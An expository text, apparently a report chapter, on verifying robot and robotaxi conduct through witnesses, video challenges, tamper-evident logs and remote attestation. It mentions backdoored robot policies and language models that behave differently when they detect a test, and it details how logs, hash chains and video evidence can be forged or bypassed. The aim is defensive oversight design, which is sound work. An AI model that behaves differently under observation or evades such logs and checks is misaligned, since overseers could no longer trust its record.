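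*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that Tesla's AI chief made in July 2026 about the company's robotaxis. If each mile is treated as a trial, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles. American police record roughly 6 million crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about one per 530,000 miles. If "notable" means roughly what the police would record, a fleet that crashed as often as American drivers do would have about an even chance of driving 380,000 miles without a notable incident. The claim is therefore favorable to Tesla but much too weak to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

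*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) cites a crowd-sourced tracker on which none of the 170 observed rides in Austin had a monitor aboard. If those rides were a random sample, they would suggest that at most about 1.8% of rides still had one. The sample wasn't random, because it depended on who chose to ride and report, and several rides may have been in the same car. Even so, the observations make it hard to believe that monitors were still common.

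### Conduct that changes under observation

The rule of three also assumes that robots behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If they don't, trials without failures put an upper limit on the failure rate for watched deliveries but not for unwatched ones.

Volkswagen exploited this gap. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

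The laboratory staff were honest and saw the whole test. They could have tested 3,000 of these cars without a failure and, by the rule of three, put the failure rate below 0.1%, even if every car exceeded the emissions limit in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

An engineer at Volkswagen had to deliberately write the software that detected emissions tests. Similar behavior in a learned model can be much harder to find, because nobody can read the rule in the code. Researchers have shown that a robot's learned policy can behave normally until a particular object or phrase appears and then do something else. Others have found that large language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and sometimes behave differently when they detect one.

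Unlike a diesel car in a laboratory emissions test, a delivery robot carries cameras. A person who follows the robot down the street to observe it will appear in its video, and whoever controls the robot can then make it operate properly until the person leaves.

### Honesty, freedom and timing

Tesla chose the guests in Burbank, and many of them had money or reputation invested in the company. That doesn't make them dishonest, and Munster was candid about his mistake. But an overseer would want some witnesses whom the company hadn't picked. The video that Musk shared to announce the rides without monitors has a similar weakness, because it came from a former Tesla AI engineer, according to Bloomberg Government.

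The best-informed witnesses are often employees, who also have the most to lose by talking. The people who described the remote operation of Optimus to Bloomberg asked not to be named. An operator can also put pressure on outside witnesses if it controls access to the depot and can bar them after an unfavourable report. Without a right of entry and some protection against reprisals, a witness scheme's reports will tend to come from people who have nothing damaging to disclose.

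How quickly a report has to arrive depends on its purpose. A court can use testimony years later, but no bystander can report a one-second collision in time to stop it. In other cases, a true report can still come too late. SlashGear notes that Tesla's share price rose by more than 4% after the company announced unsupervised rides. The news that other cars were following these rides came out within about a day, but Hurd found that it got much less attention than the launch. Anyone who bought shares because of the headline had probably done so before hearing about the other cars. The public didn't learn for at least six months that a remote operator had been driving in the July 2025 crash.

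### Live video

A live feed lets one witness look into depots in ten cities without travelling, but unlike someone at the depot, that witness may not be seeing what is happening there now. If an overseer asks to see that a robot is parked in its bay, a dishonest operator, or an intruder who controls the camera, could replay yesterday's recording or send computer-generated footage. A clock in the picture doesn't rule this out, because they could fake the clock too.

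The overseer can respond with a challenge, an instruction nobody could have predicted. For example, the overseer might pick four movements at random from a list of eight, with repeats allowed, and ask the robot to perform them in order while the camera keeps running. There are 4,096 possible sequences, so one old recording has a 1 in 4,096 chance of showing the right one. The random choice provides evidence that the video is recent, just as a fresh random number does for a signed message.

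A short deadline matters as much as the random choice, because someone with enough time could edit old clips together or generate new ones. The protection it gives depends on how fast available software can produce convincing video, and that software keeps getting faster. It also helps to include something that is hard to simulate consistently, such as having someone in the depot move a lamp across the scene while the overseer checks that the shadows change to match.

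A correct response doesn't establish which robot performed the movements. An operator whose robot has gone missing could have an identical one perform them in the same bay. The overseer needs something that ties the picture to one machine, such as a mark that is hard to copy or a reply signed with a key stored inside the robot.

Challenges also worsen the problem that a robot may behave differently when observed, because a request to wave three times makes it obvious that a test is under way. An overseer can use such a request to establish that a robot is present and responding now, but needs other evidence of how it behaves when it is not being tested.

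### What witnesses do well

For some jobs, a person on site is better than any record. A server's password check doesn't show who typed the password. A guard at the door of an operations centre can compare a face with a staff photograph, and can notice that an employee's login is in use though the employee never came to work.

Witnesses can also count machines, which establishes a minimum fleet size but only suggests the total. Avride wouldn't tell ARLnow how many robots it runs in Arlington, but anyone can stand on a corner and note the ones that pass. In Austin, enthusiasts who log sightings of Tesla's robotaxis had identified 37 by March 2026, of which at most eight had ever run without a monitor, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*. Four of the eight hadn't been seen for 30 days, and Jalopnik inferred that Tesla had halved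 its unsupervised fleet. That is plausible, but the missing cars could also have been driving where no enthusiast saw them.

A method biologists use to estimate animal populations would improve on the simple count. Suppose volunteers record 40 different delivery robots on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and 10 of Tuesday's robots were also on Monday's list. Monday's list included a quarter of the robots seen on Tuesday, so it seems to cover about a quarter of the fleet, which puts the fleet at about 160. The estimate assumes every robot is equally likely to pass a volunteer, so it misses robots that stay in the depot, but a city could still compare it with the company's figure.

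Witnesses can also inspect seals, because they can see on the spot whether a seal on a robot's casing is intact and carries the right number. They are useful, too, when an operator creates the private key it uses to sign software updates, since anyone who secretly copied the key then could sign hostile updates for years. At a key-generation ceremony, the operator creates the key in front of outsiders, on a computer with no network connection, following a published script. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, holds such ceremonies for the key that protects the top level of that system, with volunteers from several countries present. The witnesses can vouch that everyone followed the script and that nobody plugged in a memory stick, but they can't see whether the computer generated a properly random key.

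Some physical outcomes need a witness because the robot's own data doesn't include them. A delivery robot may record that its lid opened at 14:03 outside the correct address, but not whether there was a pizza inside, which the customer would know.

### Random timing, independent instruments, several witnesses

An overseer can make witnessing much stronger by choosing at random which deliveries to watch, and by choosing too late for the operator to prepare. The robot also shouldn't be able to recognise the witness. One way to prevent this is to order deliveries through ordinary customer accounts, much as mystery shoppers pose as customers.

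Watching 300 random deliveries a day at half an hour each would take 150 hours, or 19 people on eight-hour shifts, which a city could afford. If a bad update made 1% of the fleet's deliveries go visibly wrong, the witnesses would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one on the first day. A single captured robot is much harder to find. It makes 20 of the 200,000 daily deliveries, so each day's sample has about a 3% chance of including one of them, and the witnesses would need roughly 100 days to reach 95%. That assumes the captor keeps the robot that long and does something a witness would recognise as wrong.

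Witnesses can use their own instruments to check things they cannot see. A customer could put a small location tracker in a parcel and compare its route with the operator's record. The instrument has to belong to the witness. Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen's cars exceeding emissions limits because they measured the exhaust themselves, and a reading from the car's own computer would have been weak evidence.

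Using several witnesses protects against a mistake or a bribe, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of three witnesses has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand cases. If all three watch the same video feed, a single forged recording can fool them all. Many guests watched the robots in Burbank, but most saw the same show from the same side. One guest with access to the operators' room would have been a more useful witness than another hundred at the bar.

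## Audit logs and event recorders

An audit log is a time-ordered record of a robot's commands, sensor data, decisions and software changes. A guest in the operators' room in Burbank could have seen which Tesla employee was controlling which robot, but anyone who needed to know a month later would have to rely on such a log.

### What a log has to contain

If a delivery robot waited for an hour outside a house where nobody had ordered anything, an investigator would want to know who told it to wait, what it sensed there, what its software decided, and which version was running.

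The robot's log needs to record each command, when it arrived, the account and key used to send it, and the route it took, such as the mobile network or a Bluetooth link. These records identify the account but not the person using it. A separate log on the operator's server helps because a command that appears only in the robot's log probably reached the robot some other way. The server's log also records changes that never reach the robot, such as Azdoufal's changes to the Eiliko toy's instructions.

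The log should contain both the sensor data and the software's interpretation of it. Investigators of the Tempe crash could work out how Uber's software had interpreted the scene because the car had recorded the software's successive classifications.

A learned model's decisions are harder to record, because there may be no reason for them that anyone could write down. The best substitute is to save the model's exact inputs, any random numbers it used and a hash of the model, so that an engineer can rerun the model and get the same output.

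The entry for the software version needs a separate check, by remote attestation, because altered software could write the approved version number.

### What existing recorders keep

| Recorder | Main contents | How far back | Main gap for an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder in a car | Speed, braking and similar readings | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | What the software perceived, who commanded it |
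| Data storage system for automated driving | Whether the system or a person was driving, takeover requests, failures | Until new entries replace old ones | Camera images and other raw sensor data |
| Robot middleware recording | Any messages the engineer selects | Until the disk is full | Whatever the engineer didn't select |
| Ethical black box | Sensor readings, motor positions, decisions | Until new entries replace old ones | Optional fields that the maker leaves out |

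Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a short set of readings when the car crashes. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Manufacturers have four years to phase this in, starting with a quarter of the vehicles they build in the year from September 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026).

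The EU regulation on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes from their data the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. This protects drivers' privacy, but it means an investigator needs other evidence to establish that a file came from a particular car and crash.

UN rules require a second device, the data storage system for automated driving, in cars with automated lane keeping. Doherty (2021), in a presentation on the UN's work, says the two recorders are meant to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, UN delegates agreed that the storage system's data could also help settle liability, but that this wasn't the system's main purpose.

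Knowing whether a person or the system was driving is less useful for a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat. The draft UN regulation on automated driving should require more data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on the data that the storage system will need to record for monitoring safety as well as investigating incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the UN group has moved its guidance into an annex of the draft.

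In late 2025 the group was also debating a recording trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 10 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Such a trigger could save data from near misses, which a crash trigger can't. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal from the European Commission and a separate position from trade bodies for carmakers and their suppliers.

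Engineers can record far more on robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robot software. The components of a ROS robot exchange messages on named channels called topics, and a recording tool saves the messages from any topics an engineer selects. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (2024), Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues recorded 15 topics from a simulated hospital robot, including camera images, laser scans, the planned path and the speed commands to the motors. An investigator can replay such a recording to give the robot's software the same inputs again. But if the engineer selected topics only to study navigation, the recording may omit a stranger's commands.

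### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it ethical because they considered it irresponsible to deploy robots among people without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) endorsed the idea but left open what the box should record, how often, for how long, and how to protect privacy.

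The project built test versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and then published a draft standard (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). The draft, in Winfield, van Maris and colleagues' *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), has fields for sensor readings, for the position the software demanded of each motor and the position the motor reached, and for each decision and its reason. It also has separate fields for the robot's clock and the recorder's clock, because a two-second difference between them could make it look as if the robot braked before an impact when it braked after.

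Nearly all of these fields are optional, including the robot's version number. A maker could fill in only housekeeping data, such as the time, and still comply. The checksum at the end of each record catches accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger can change the record and compute a new checksum. This was a first draft, written to attract comments. A later version would have to make the fields for decisions and software versions compulsory to be much use to an overseer.

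The researchers then tested the idea on a staged accident. In February 2024 volunteers in Bristol acted out a warehouse scene in which a worker, Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell. Later a box dropped on Paul and knocked him out. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that two investigators who hadn't seen the scene interviewed everyone and read the black box data, which contained 12 values per second.

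Every value fell to zero when Paul was hurt, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data contained no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which supported Paul, but an unplanned fault that day had stopped the recorder from logging the muscle sensors. The fault was the more instructive part of the trial because it showed that a recorder can fail too. In other circumstances, a column of zeros might have come from a broken recorder instead of a dead battery.

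### Storage and privacy

The camera in the simulated hospital produced about 26 images a second of roughly one megabyte each, or 95 gigabytes an hour. If each of the 10,000 robots in the imaginary fleet produced images at that rate for ten hours a day, the firm would have to store about 9.5 million gigabytes a day. The speed commands to the motors came to less than 10 megabytes an hour, or under 1,000 gigabytes a day for the whole fleet.

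An operator can therefore keep commands for years but must delete most video quickly. Deleting video also protects privacy. The command log is less intrusive, but it still reveals households' habits, such as ordering pizza every Friday, so the operator should restrict who can read it.

Deleting old data automatically works well for crashes, because somebody usually knows at once that a crash has happened. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. An operator may take weeks to notice that a robot has been captured. If the captor uses it to film through windows and never hits anything, no crash trigger will go off, and the recorder will eventually overwrite the evidence.

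### The hash chain

An intruder who can't wait may try to edit the log. The usual way to expose this is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

Here m_i is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_i is the resulting hash. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

In a toy hash chain small enough to check by hand, a number stands for the text of each entry, and each entry's hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (entry's number). The starting hash is 25. The first entry's number is 31, which gives 7 × 25 + 31 = 206, so its hash is 06. Ben, an employee, has ordered a robot to wait outside a house, and he later edits the log to blame Ana. His edit changes the number for entry 2 from 45 to 52.

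| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after Ben's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:00, Ana orders a delivery to Elm Street | 31 | 06 | 06 |
| 2. 14:20, Ben orders an hour's wait | 45 | 87 | 94 |
| 3. 15:20, software chooses the route home | 12 | 21 | 70 |
| 4. 15:40, robot reaches the depot | 77 | 24 | 67 |

If Ben leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the second one will get 94 instead of 87. If he corrects it, the third hash no longer matches, and correcting the third makes the fourth wrong. He has to keep correcting hashes until he changes the last one from 24 to 67, and an overseer who wrote down 24 will notice.

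With only 100 possible hashes, Ben could look for a false entry whose number happened to give the right result. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, so this search is impractical with a real chain.

### What a valid chain can hide

If nobody wrote down 24, Ben can replace all the later hashes, and the rewritten chain will pass every check. For this reason, *Traceable World State*, an October 2026 paper on robot logs, describes its own log as tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Detecting a complete replacement requires something that Ben can't forge or change, such as a digital signature or a separate copy of the last hash.

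Ben could also delete everything after entry 1. The remaining hash would still be correct, and the log would look as if somebody had switched off the robot shortly after 14:00. An unaltered log can also end abruptly if a crash cuts the power while the robot is writing its last entry. *Traceable World State* leaves recovery from an interrupted final write outside the scope of its first prototype. An accident recorder needs this recovery because the last entry is likely to be the most important.

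Ben could also send his order by a route that the logger doesn't cover. The whole chain would still be valid, because nobody altered it, but it wouldn't contain the order.

### Keys that the robot erases

A robot can make its log harder to forge by using a message authentication code, a hash that depends on a secret key as well as the log's text. A forger can't compute a valid code without the key. But the robot needs the key to write its log, so an intruder who takes over the robot will find it there.

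The remedy is to change the key after every entry. The robot computes the next key by hashing the current one, k_(i+1) = H(k_i), and erases the current one. An investigator who holds a copy of the first key can compute all the others and check the whole log. An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds only the key for that entry, and because nobody can run a hash function backwards, he can't recover the key for entry 999.

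The intruder can still forge everything from entry 1,000 onwards. He can also delete earlier entries, but he can't write convincing replacements, so he leaves a gap. If he deletes the last hundred entries and stops the log, an investigator may mistake this for a power failure. This kind of deletion is easier to detect if the robot writes an entry every few seconds, even when nothing is happening, and sends some of the entries elsewhere.

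*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) adapts a file system called SealFS that protects earlier entries in a similar way. Before logging starts, a hardware security module, which is a separate protected device, generates a long random stream of key material, and another machine holds a copy for investigators. Entries written between start-up and the moment an intruder gains full control remain verifiable. The researchers had not yet done a case study on ROS, where the volume of messages would be demanding. Speed also matters on ordinary computers, and *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents an auditing system designed for high performance.

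### Sending the latest hash elsewhere

Anchoring means sending the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control, such as a regulator or an insurer. If a robot does this every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes without being caught. He also can't delete more than that from the end of the log undetected, because the outside party holds a hash of the missing entries. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so all 10,000 robots would send about 46 megabytes a day.

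Fernández-Becerra and colleagues protect privacy by starting each chain with 32 random bytes, so that two recordings that begin with the same message don't produce the same hash. They anchored their hospital robot's chain on a simulated copy of Ethereum, a public blockchain. Many computers jointly hold a blockchain's records, which makes it very hard for any one of them to change old entries.

Across 108 runs, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues found that hashing one message in every 100 reduced the number of messages recorded by less than 5% compared with ordinary recording. Hashing one in every 10 could reduce it by over 30% on topics with around 100 messages a second or more. Memory and processor use barely changed.

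But the procedure adds only the selected messages to the chain. The robot sent about 18 speed commands a second, so when it protected one in 100, it protected one every five and a half seconds. A delivery robot moving at 2.2 metres per second would cover 12 metres in that time. Someone could alter the 99 commands in between without changing any hash, so the paper goes too far in suggesting that the system exposes any alteration to the recording.

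White and Caiazza, in *Black Block Recorder*, avoid this gap by linking every message into a chain on the robot and sending only occasional hashes to the blockchain. Their recorder runs in a protected part of the computer and signs each batch of hashes before the robot signs it too. To add a forged batch, the recorder and the robot's maker would have to collude. They also found that stronger protection led to more dropped messages, and they had yet to measure the overhead of running the blockchain.

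An operator can delete private video and the chain will still pass its checks if the robot puts the hash of each clip into the chain instead of the clip. An overseer can then see that a deleted clip existed, though nobody can recover what was in it. Short entries such as street addresses need a secret random number mixed in before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every address in the city and look for a match.

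### Components that may lie

Erasing keys and anchoring don't help if an entry was false when a component wrote it. Robots often combine software from several suppliers, and a supplier whose component caused a crash has a reason to make another supplier's component look responsible. *ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) presents an accountable data-logging protocol for this situation.

In one example, a camera component sends a picture of a stop sign to a component that recognises signs. The recogniser misses the sign, and its log contains a different picture with no sign in it. The camera component's log shows the stop sign, and an investigator can't tell which log is false.

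Under the protocol, the camera component numbers each picture, signs a hash of the number and the picture, and sends the signature with them. The recogniser gets no more pictures until it returns its own signed hash as a receipt. Each component then logs both signatures. The recogniser's supplier would need the camera component's signature on a false picture to back it up. If the recogniser logs nothing, its receipt is still in the camera component's log. The numbering prevents either side from presenting an old signature as a new one.

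Yoon and Shao prove that this logging scheme exposes every false or missing entry if no two components collude. Two components from the same supplier might collude, and if neither logs an exchange, no evidence of it remains. The proof also assumes a trustworthy log server and software that always signs correctly. In the test car, the components and their keys were on the same computer, so someone who captured the whole computer could probably defeat the scheme. The scheme is better suited to determining which supplier is at fault than to exposing someone who has captured the car's computer.

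Yoon and Shao tested the protocol on a self-driving car one-tenth of normal size. Average processor use was 77% without logging, 83% with ordinary logging and 89% with the protocol. The log grew by only 1.1%, because a signature is tiny compared with a picture. Hashing and signing a picture took about 3.5 milliseconds, and the receiver repeated the work, so each picture arrived about 7 milliseconds late. A full-sized car at 50 km/h would travel about 10 centimetres in that time. This overhead looks tolerable, but a processor at 89% has little capacity left for the extra sensors of a full-sized car. Yoon and Shao acknowledge that they still need to test the protocol on one.

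### Custody: the Cruise collision

An overseer who never sees a log can't use it, however well it is protected. Custody, meaning who holds the log and who must hand it over, is a separate problem that cryptography mostly doesn't solve.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

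The first clip the Cruise car sent back was 14 seconds long and ended before the car moved again, but within hours staff obtained a longer video that showed the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At those meetings, staff played the full video, or tried to, but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise then left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA.

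California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and bad judgement more than a plan to deceive, but the firm was working for Cruise, and Cruise's later admission makes that explanation harder to accept.

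A hash chain would have made little difference, because a valid hash would have proved only that the 14-second clip was unaltered, and the clip stopped too soon. Requiring Cruise to hand over the original recording for a fixed period would have been more useful. That period could have run from 30 seconds before the first impact until the car had stood still for five minutes. Officials could then have watched the recording on their own equipment, without relying on Cruise's description.

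### Custody: *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and reaching for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot requires an attentive driver, so the car wasn't an autonomous robot, but the same dispute over data could arise with one.

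Within minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a file of video and other data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later maintained that it didn't have the file. The plaintiffs' experts examined the car's Autopilot computer, recovered the data, and found a record of the upload. Tesla then located the file on its own servers. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle and a person near it.

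Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the file clumsily but had not concealed it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury considered claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict doesn't establish that anyone hid the file on purpose.

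The plaintiffs could recover the data because the car's computer had survived and the deleted file was still readable. Future investigators may find less data in the vehicle itself. A co-chair of the UN's recorder group told delegates that the storage system for automated driving might move off the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would protect the data from fire and theft, but if the manufacturer runs the servers, investigators would depend entirely on the manufacturer for access.

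Whenever a car uploads a crash file, it could give its owner a signed receipt listing the file's name, time and hash. The receipt would reveal none of the video, but the police in Key Largo could have used it to ask for the file by name.

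## Remote attestation: proving what software a robot runs

A signed receipt could show which crash file a car uploaded, but not which software was driving the car at the time. A version number in the file wouldn't prove that either, so an investigator needs evidence from a part of the car that the driving software can't control.

Remote attestation gives a distant party evidence of what software a robot is running. The device being checked is called the prover, and the party that judges its evidence is the verifier. The evidence comes from the prover's root of trust, so a physical attack on that component can undermine the attestation.

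### From challenge to decision

Engineers have designed many attestation protocols. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for them, in which the prover is called the "attester". The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, but it describes an architecture and isn't itself a standard.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Job | Example at a delivery depot |
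|---|---|---|
| Attester (prover) | Produces evidence about its own software | The robot |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A server run by the operator or a regulator |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The system that assigns deliveries |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware behind the evidence | The maker of the robot or its security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of approved software | Usually the robot's maker |

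Suppose a robot asks for its first delivery of the day.

1. The verifier sends the robot a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The robot's root of trust gathers the measurements, meaning the hashes of the software that the robot has loaded.
3. The root of trust signs the random number and the hashes together, using a private key that the rest of the robot can't read. This signed message is the evidence.
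4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with the reference values.
5. The relying party receives the verifier's result and decides whether to give the robot a delivery.

Each check blocks a different way of cheating. The random number stops an altered robot from replaying evidence recorded before it was altered. If the endorser hadn't vouched for the signing key, someone could use a laptop to sign a list of approved hashes and pass the laptop off as a robot.

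A valid endorsement shows that evidence comes from genuine hardware, but the hardware may belong to someone else. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A robot operator likewise needs a list of the keys in its own robots. If a maker put the same attestation key in every robot, as Unitree did with other secret keys in its G1, a verifier couldn't tell from the evidence which robot had produced it.

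In the "background-check" model of attestation, the robot gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the "passport" model, the robot collects a signed result from the verifier and shows it to several relying parties, such as a depot gate and the lift in a block of flats. The lift then doesn't have to contact a verifier each time, but the result may be hours old when the robot presents it. Both models depend on reaching the verifier at some point, so an operator has to decide in advance what a robot should do when it has no signal.

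A robot can also be the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that dangerous equipment could accept commands only from devices that have passed attestation. A robot that followed this rule would ignore a server whose software an intruder had altered, but the rule would not stop an intruder who used a stolen staff login on a server with approved software.

### Measurement at start-up

A robot can measure its software as it starts up. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a small program in read-only memory runs first and computes the hash of the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can then measure the robot's driving software.

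An altered bootloader can be detected because the program that runs before it has already stored the bootloader's hash where the bootloader can't change it. No program runs before the first one to measure it, so the first program must be one that an intruder can't change. Adding a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) doesn't remove this requirement, because a TPM protects and signs the values that other components give it but doesn't measure anything itself.

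Most robots also contain more than one computer. A lidar unit and a motor controller may each run their own software, which the main computer's hash doesn't cover. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead part collects it and sends it to the verifier. If the motor controller can't produce evidence, an overseer can't verify the software that operates the brakes, even with proof of the program that decides when to brake.

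The measurements also have to include the learned model and the settings, because someone could replace either without changing the ordinary code. Hashing a 14-gigabyte model at a gigabyte per second takes 14 seconds. That delay is acceptable before the robot leaves its depot, but it matters if the robot has to prove its integrity before entering a junction.

The list of reference values needs maintenance too. While an operator gradually updates a fleet, the verifier has to accept both the old and new software versions. If nobody later removes the old version from the list, a robot still running it will pass, even if it has a flaw that the operator fixed in the new version months ago. The operator should also keep the attestation evidence confidential, because an attacker can use it to find robots with weak software.

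### Between checking and use

Suppose a robot measures its software at 6 a.m. and the verifier challenges it with a random number at 3 p.m. The signature on the evidence will be a few seconds old, but the measurements will be nine hours old. If an intruder altered the driving program in the robot's memory at noon, the robot would still pass. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the random number shows only that the robot signed the evidence after the challenge. The measurements may have been stored long before that.

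Measuring the software again at 3 p.m. would help, but an intruder could alter it one second later. No protocol can remove this gap between checking and use. An overseer can only set a maximum age for the evidence.

To apply such a limit, the verifier has to know how old the evidence is. The robot could add a signed timestamp, but many protected environments have no clock and would have to trust an outside one. For a fleet, a server can instead broadcast a new identifier every few minutes, and each robot includes the latest one in its evidence. This is less work for the verifier than tracking 10,000 separate random numbers.

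### Attesting code while it runs

An intruder can sometimes change what a program does without changing its file. By exploiting a bug, he may be able to make the program run its approved instructions in an order the programmers never intended, or he may change a value it relies on, such as the destination. The program's hash is still correct in both cases.

Control-flow attestation addresses the first problem by recording the order in which instructions run. *C-FLAT* (2016), an early system of this kind, did so for the controller of a syringe pump. Each step through the code updated a running hash, so the verifier could tell from the final value exactly which path the program had taken. The system stored loop information separately, because otherwise every possible number of repetitions would have needed its own reference value. The records were small, at most 1,527 bytes for setting the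 quantity and 1,179 bytes for moving the syringe.

*C-FLAT* attested what the pump did immediately after an outside input. A delivery drone may fly for half an hour without receiving a command, and its controller runs the whole time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, counted more than 3.1 million control-flow events a second in the drone controller ArduCopter during a test flight. Applying existing methods to all these events added 522% overhead, enough to stop the drone from flying. One of the controller's loops runs 400 times a second, so each round has to finish within 2.5 milliseconds, but with that overhead a one-millisecond task would take 6.2 milliseconds.

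The researchers reduced the work by dividing the software into isolated compartments and letting the engineer mark some as critical. Their system, also called ARI, records the detailed path only inside the critical compartments. Elsewhere it records transfers between compartments and the time of each. When the attitude controller, which keeps the drone level, was in a critical compartment, the overhead fell to 10.7%, so the one-millisecond task would take about 1.1 milliseconds. No real-time task missed its deadline.

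Leaving some compartments out of the detailed measurements is reasonable because the compartments are isolated from each other. Without that isolation, an intruder could use a bug in unimportant video software to make the drone drop its parcel in mid-air, and the detailed measurements of the flight software might not show where the order came from.

Wang and colleagues also wanted to prove that the drone acted on time, because even a correct adjustment can destabilise the drone if it arrives late. Recording the time of every event would have been too slow, so ARI records when a critical compartment starts and finishes. The verifier later reruns the recorded path to work out the timing in between.

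This made it practical to attest a whole mission, at least for a drone of this kind. But somebody has to decide beforehand which code is critical, and the 10.7% depends on that decision. A policy that covers only the attitude controller would produce little detail about the camera software, which a captor would use to film through windows. ARI also assumes that nobody can bypass its recording instructions or tamper with its clock.

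The verifier may not see the log until the drone lands, because connections during a flight are often poor. Wang and colleagues compare the system to a flight recorder, and it may similarly help explain a crash without preventing it.

*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the vehicle do part of the checking itself to reduce this delay. The vehicle divides the program's path into short segments, checks each one, and stores the results so that it doesn't have to repeat the checks. The remote verifier does the full check, which takes account of how the program reached each point. That context can matter because a function may be allowed to return to any of ten places in the program, but should return only to the one that called it this time.

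The vehicle also checks the values of critical variables and where it reads them from, which helps against an intruder who changes data without changing the order of instructions. The researchers tested the system on autopilots for robotic vehicles. They report that the overhead stayed within real-time limits and that operations ran faster than with the best earlier methods. An onboard check can catch some attacks in time to respond, but the vehicle still has to wait for the verifier to detect attacks that only the full check would reveal.

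Even a perfect record of a robot's instructions may not show how it moved. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TAT*, point out that existing attestation methods don't capture a robot arm's motion, even though someone who changes its position or speed settings can ruin a product or damage equipment. Their system combines joint measurements with program events and compares the result with the arm's intended path. It increased execution time by at most 0.14% and memory use by at most 2.30%.

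That is very little overhead for evidence about physical conduct, but the method suits a factory arm much better than a delivery robot. The arm repeats a path that an engineer chose in advance. A delivery robot has to work out a new path whenever something like a pram blocks the pavement, so the verifier has no fixed path to compare with the one the robot took.

### A vehicle approaching a junction

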